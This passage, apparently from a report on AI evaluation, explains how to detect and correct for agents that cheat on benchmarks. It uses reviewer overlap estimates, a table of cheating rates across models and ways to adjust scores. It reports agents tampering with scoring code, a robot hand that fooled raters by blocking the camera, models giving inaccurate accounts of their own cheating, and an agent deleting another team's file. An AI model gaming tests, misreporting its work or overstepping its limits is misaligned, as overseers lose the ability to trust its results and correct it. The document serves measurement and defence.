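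Atinafu and Cohen (2026) check whether agents that build machine-learning models cheat by changing the code that calculates their score or by training the model on data reserved for the final test. Each attempt starts in a fresh workspace, and the system records every change to the code and every file the agent opens. A reviewer can use these records to detect such cheating even when the result looks normal. This method, too, covers only the kinds of cheating that its designers thought of.

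### What two reviewers can learn from each other

Two reviewers can estimate how many exploits they have both missed, even if neither knows their own detection rate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say the first reviewer finds 12 exploits among the 60 successes. A second reviewer, who works separately, finds 10, and 6 of those are also on the first reviewer's list. The second reviewer therefore caught 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If the second reviewer catches about half of all exploits, and found 10, there must be about 20 in total:

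12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different exploits, so about 4 remain.

This calculation assumes that the exploits one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to notice the obvious exploits and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there are 34 exploits, 14 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting each obvious one and a 10% chance of spotting each subtle one. On average, each would find about 12, with about 7 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 20. The reviewers would think they had missed about 3 exploits when they had missed more than 17.

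In the extreme case, neither reviewer can see the exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. People watched video clips of the hand and picked the ones in which it seemed to be doing better. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were holding the object. Ten reviewers watching the same video might all have agreed that the hand was working, but their agreement would not have been evidence that it was grasping the object. A reviewer with a second camera would have seen the trick at once. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

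It is therefore better to combine reviewers who work in different ways. Gabor and colleagues compared three methods of detecting cheating, and checked them against human review: hidden test cases, a language model that reads the agent's work, and an automatic check for changes to the test files. The language model was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and the hidden tests added very little. That may mean that few exploits remained, or that both methods missed the same ones. Their agreement is therefore more reassuring for clear cases than for ambiguous ones.

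Asking an agent whether it cheated is not reliable either. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, all five leading models took shortcuts that the rules banned. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked them afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

Human experts can also start with mistaken ideas about what they will find. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that when she helped investigate a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, she was surprised by both its scale and what the agents were trying to achieve.

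### How often current agents cheat

The broadest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages these shares. It keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

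| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models near the top of the table mean little. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

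In these results, more capable agents did not always cheat more. Greater capability makes an agent better at finding exploits, but developers can also train it not to use them. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than the earlier Opus 5, and the two models that did best on this measure are among the most capable available. Some of the improvement could be an illusion if newer models cheat in ways that are harder to detect. But even if Gray Swan caught only 30% of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating, the true rate would be about 2.7% instead of the measured 0.8%, still far below the rates for most of the other models.

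Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a flaw to score well. Its definition includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space on a shared computer system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This was a serious failure but not a trick for raising a score, so it would be a mistake to subtract these percentages from a model's results on other tests. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

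Rates of cheating depend heavily on the task. MIRI's survey quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. Many of these efforts to cheat may have failed. Failed efforts still matter for judging how trustworthy an agent is, but they don't raise its score, so an estimate of how much of the score is genuine should count only the successful ones.

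NIST used an automatic tool to search for successful cheating in the records of older tests, which researchers had run for other purposes. People then confirmed every case NIST reported. This review removes false alarms, but it cannot recover cases the tool never flagged. NIST therefore describes its figures as what the tool detected, not as a claim about how often any model cheats. One kind of cheating it found was using information that would not be available in the real situation the test was meant to imitate, as a student might find last year's answers online.

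### Correcting a score

In the worst case, a perfect score can reflect no ability. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems fix software bugs, a nine-line file made every test show as passed, which gave a score of 100% without fixing any bugs.

Most cases are less clear-cut and have more than one reasonable correction. Suppose the agent in the earlier example succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks, and 12 of those successes were exploits.

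| Correction | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 12 exploits as failures | 48 / 100 | 48% |
| Leave those 12 tasks out | 48 / 88 | 55% |
| Fix the flaws and repeat the 12 tasks, of which the agent now solves 5 | (48 + 5) / 100 | 53% |

Scoring exploits as failures gives an accurate count of the tasks the agent completed properly. But it may underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that finds a shortcut has no reason to try anything else. Scoring the NetHack agent's hallucinations as failures, without further testing, would have led to the conclusion that the method could not find the Oracle, but it did so in the repaired version of the task.

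The second correction assumes that the agent would have done as well on the 12 tasks as on the others. This overestimates the agent's ability if it uses exploits mainly when a task is too hard for it. The third correction, the repair test, gives the best answer when it is feasible, but it takes more work because somebody has to find and fix every flaw without changing the task's difficulty.

None of these corrections accounts for exploits that nobody has found. If a second reviewer raises the number of known exploits from 12 to 16, counting them all as failures lowers the score from 48% to 44%. Subtracting the 4 further exploits estimated from the two reviews would lower it to 40%, although nobody could say which 4 of the remaining 44 successes were exploits.
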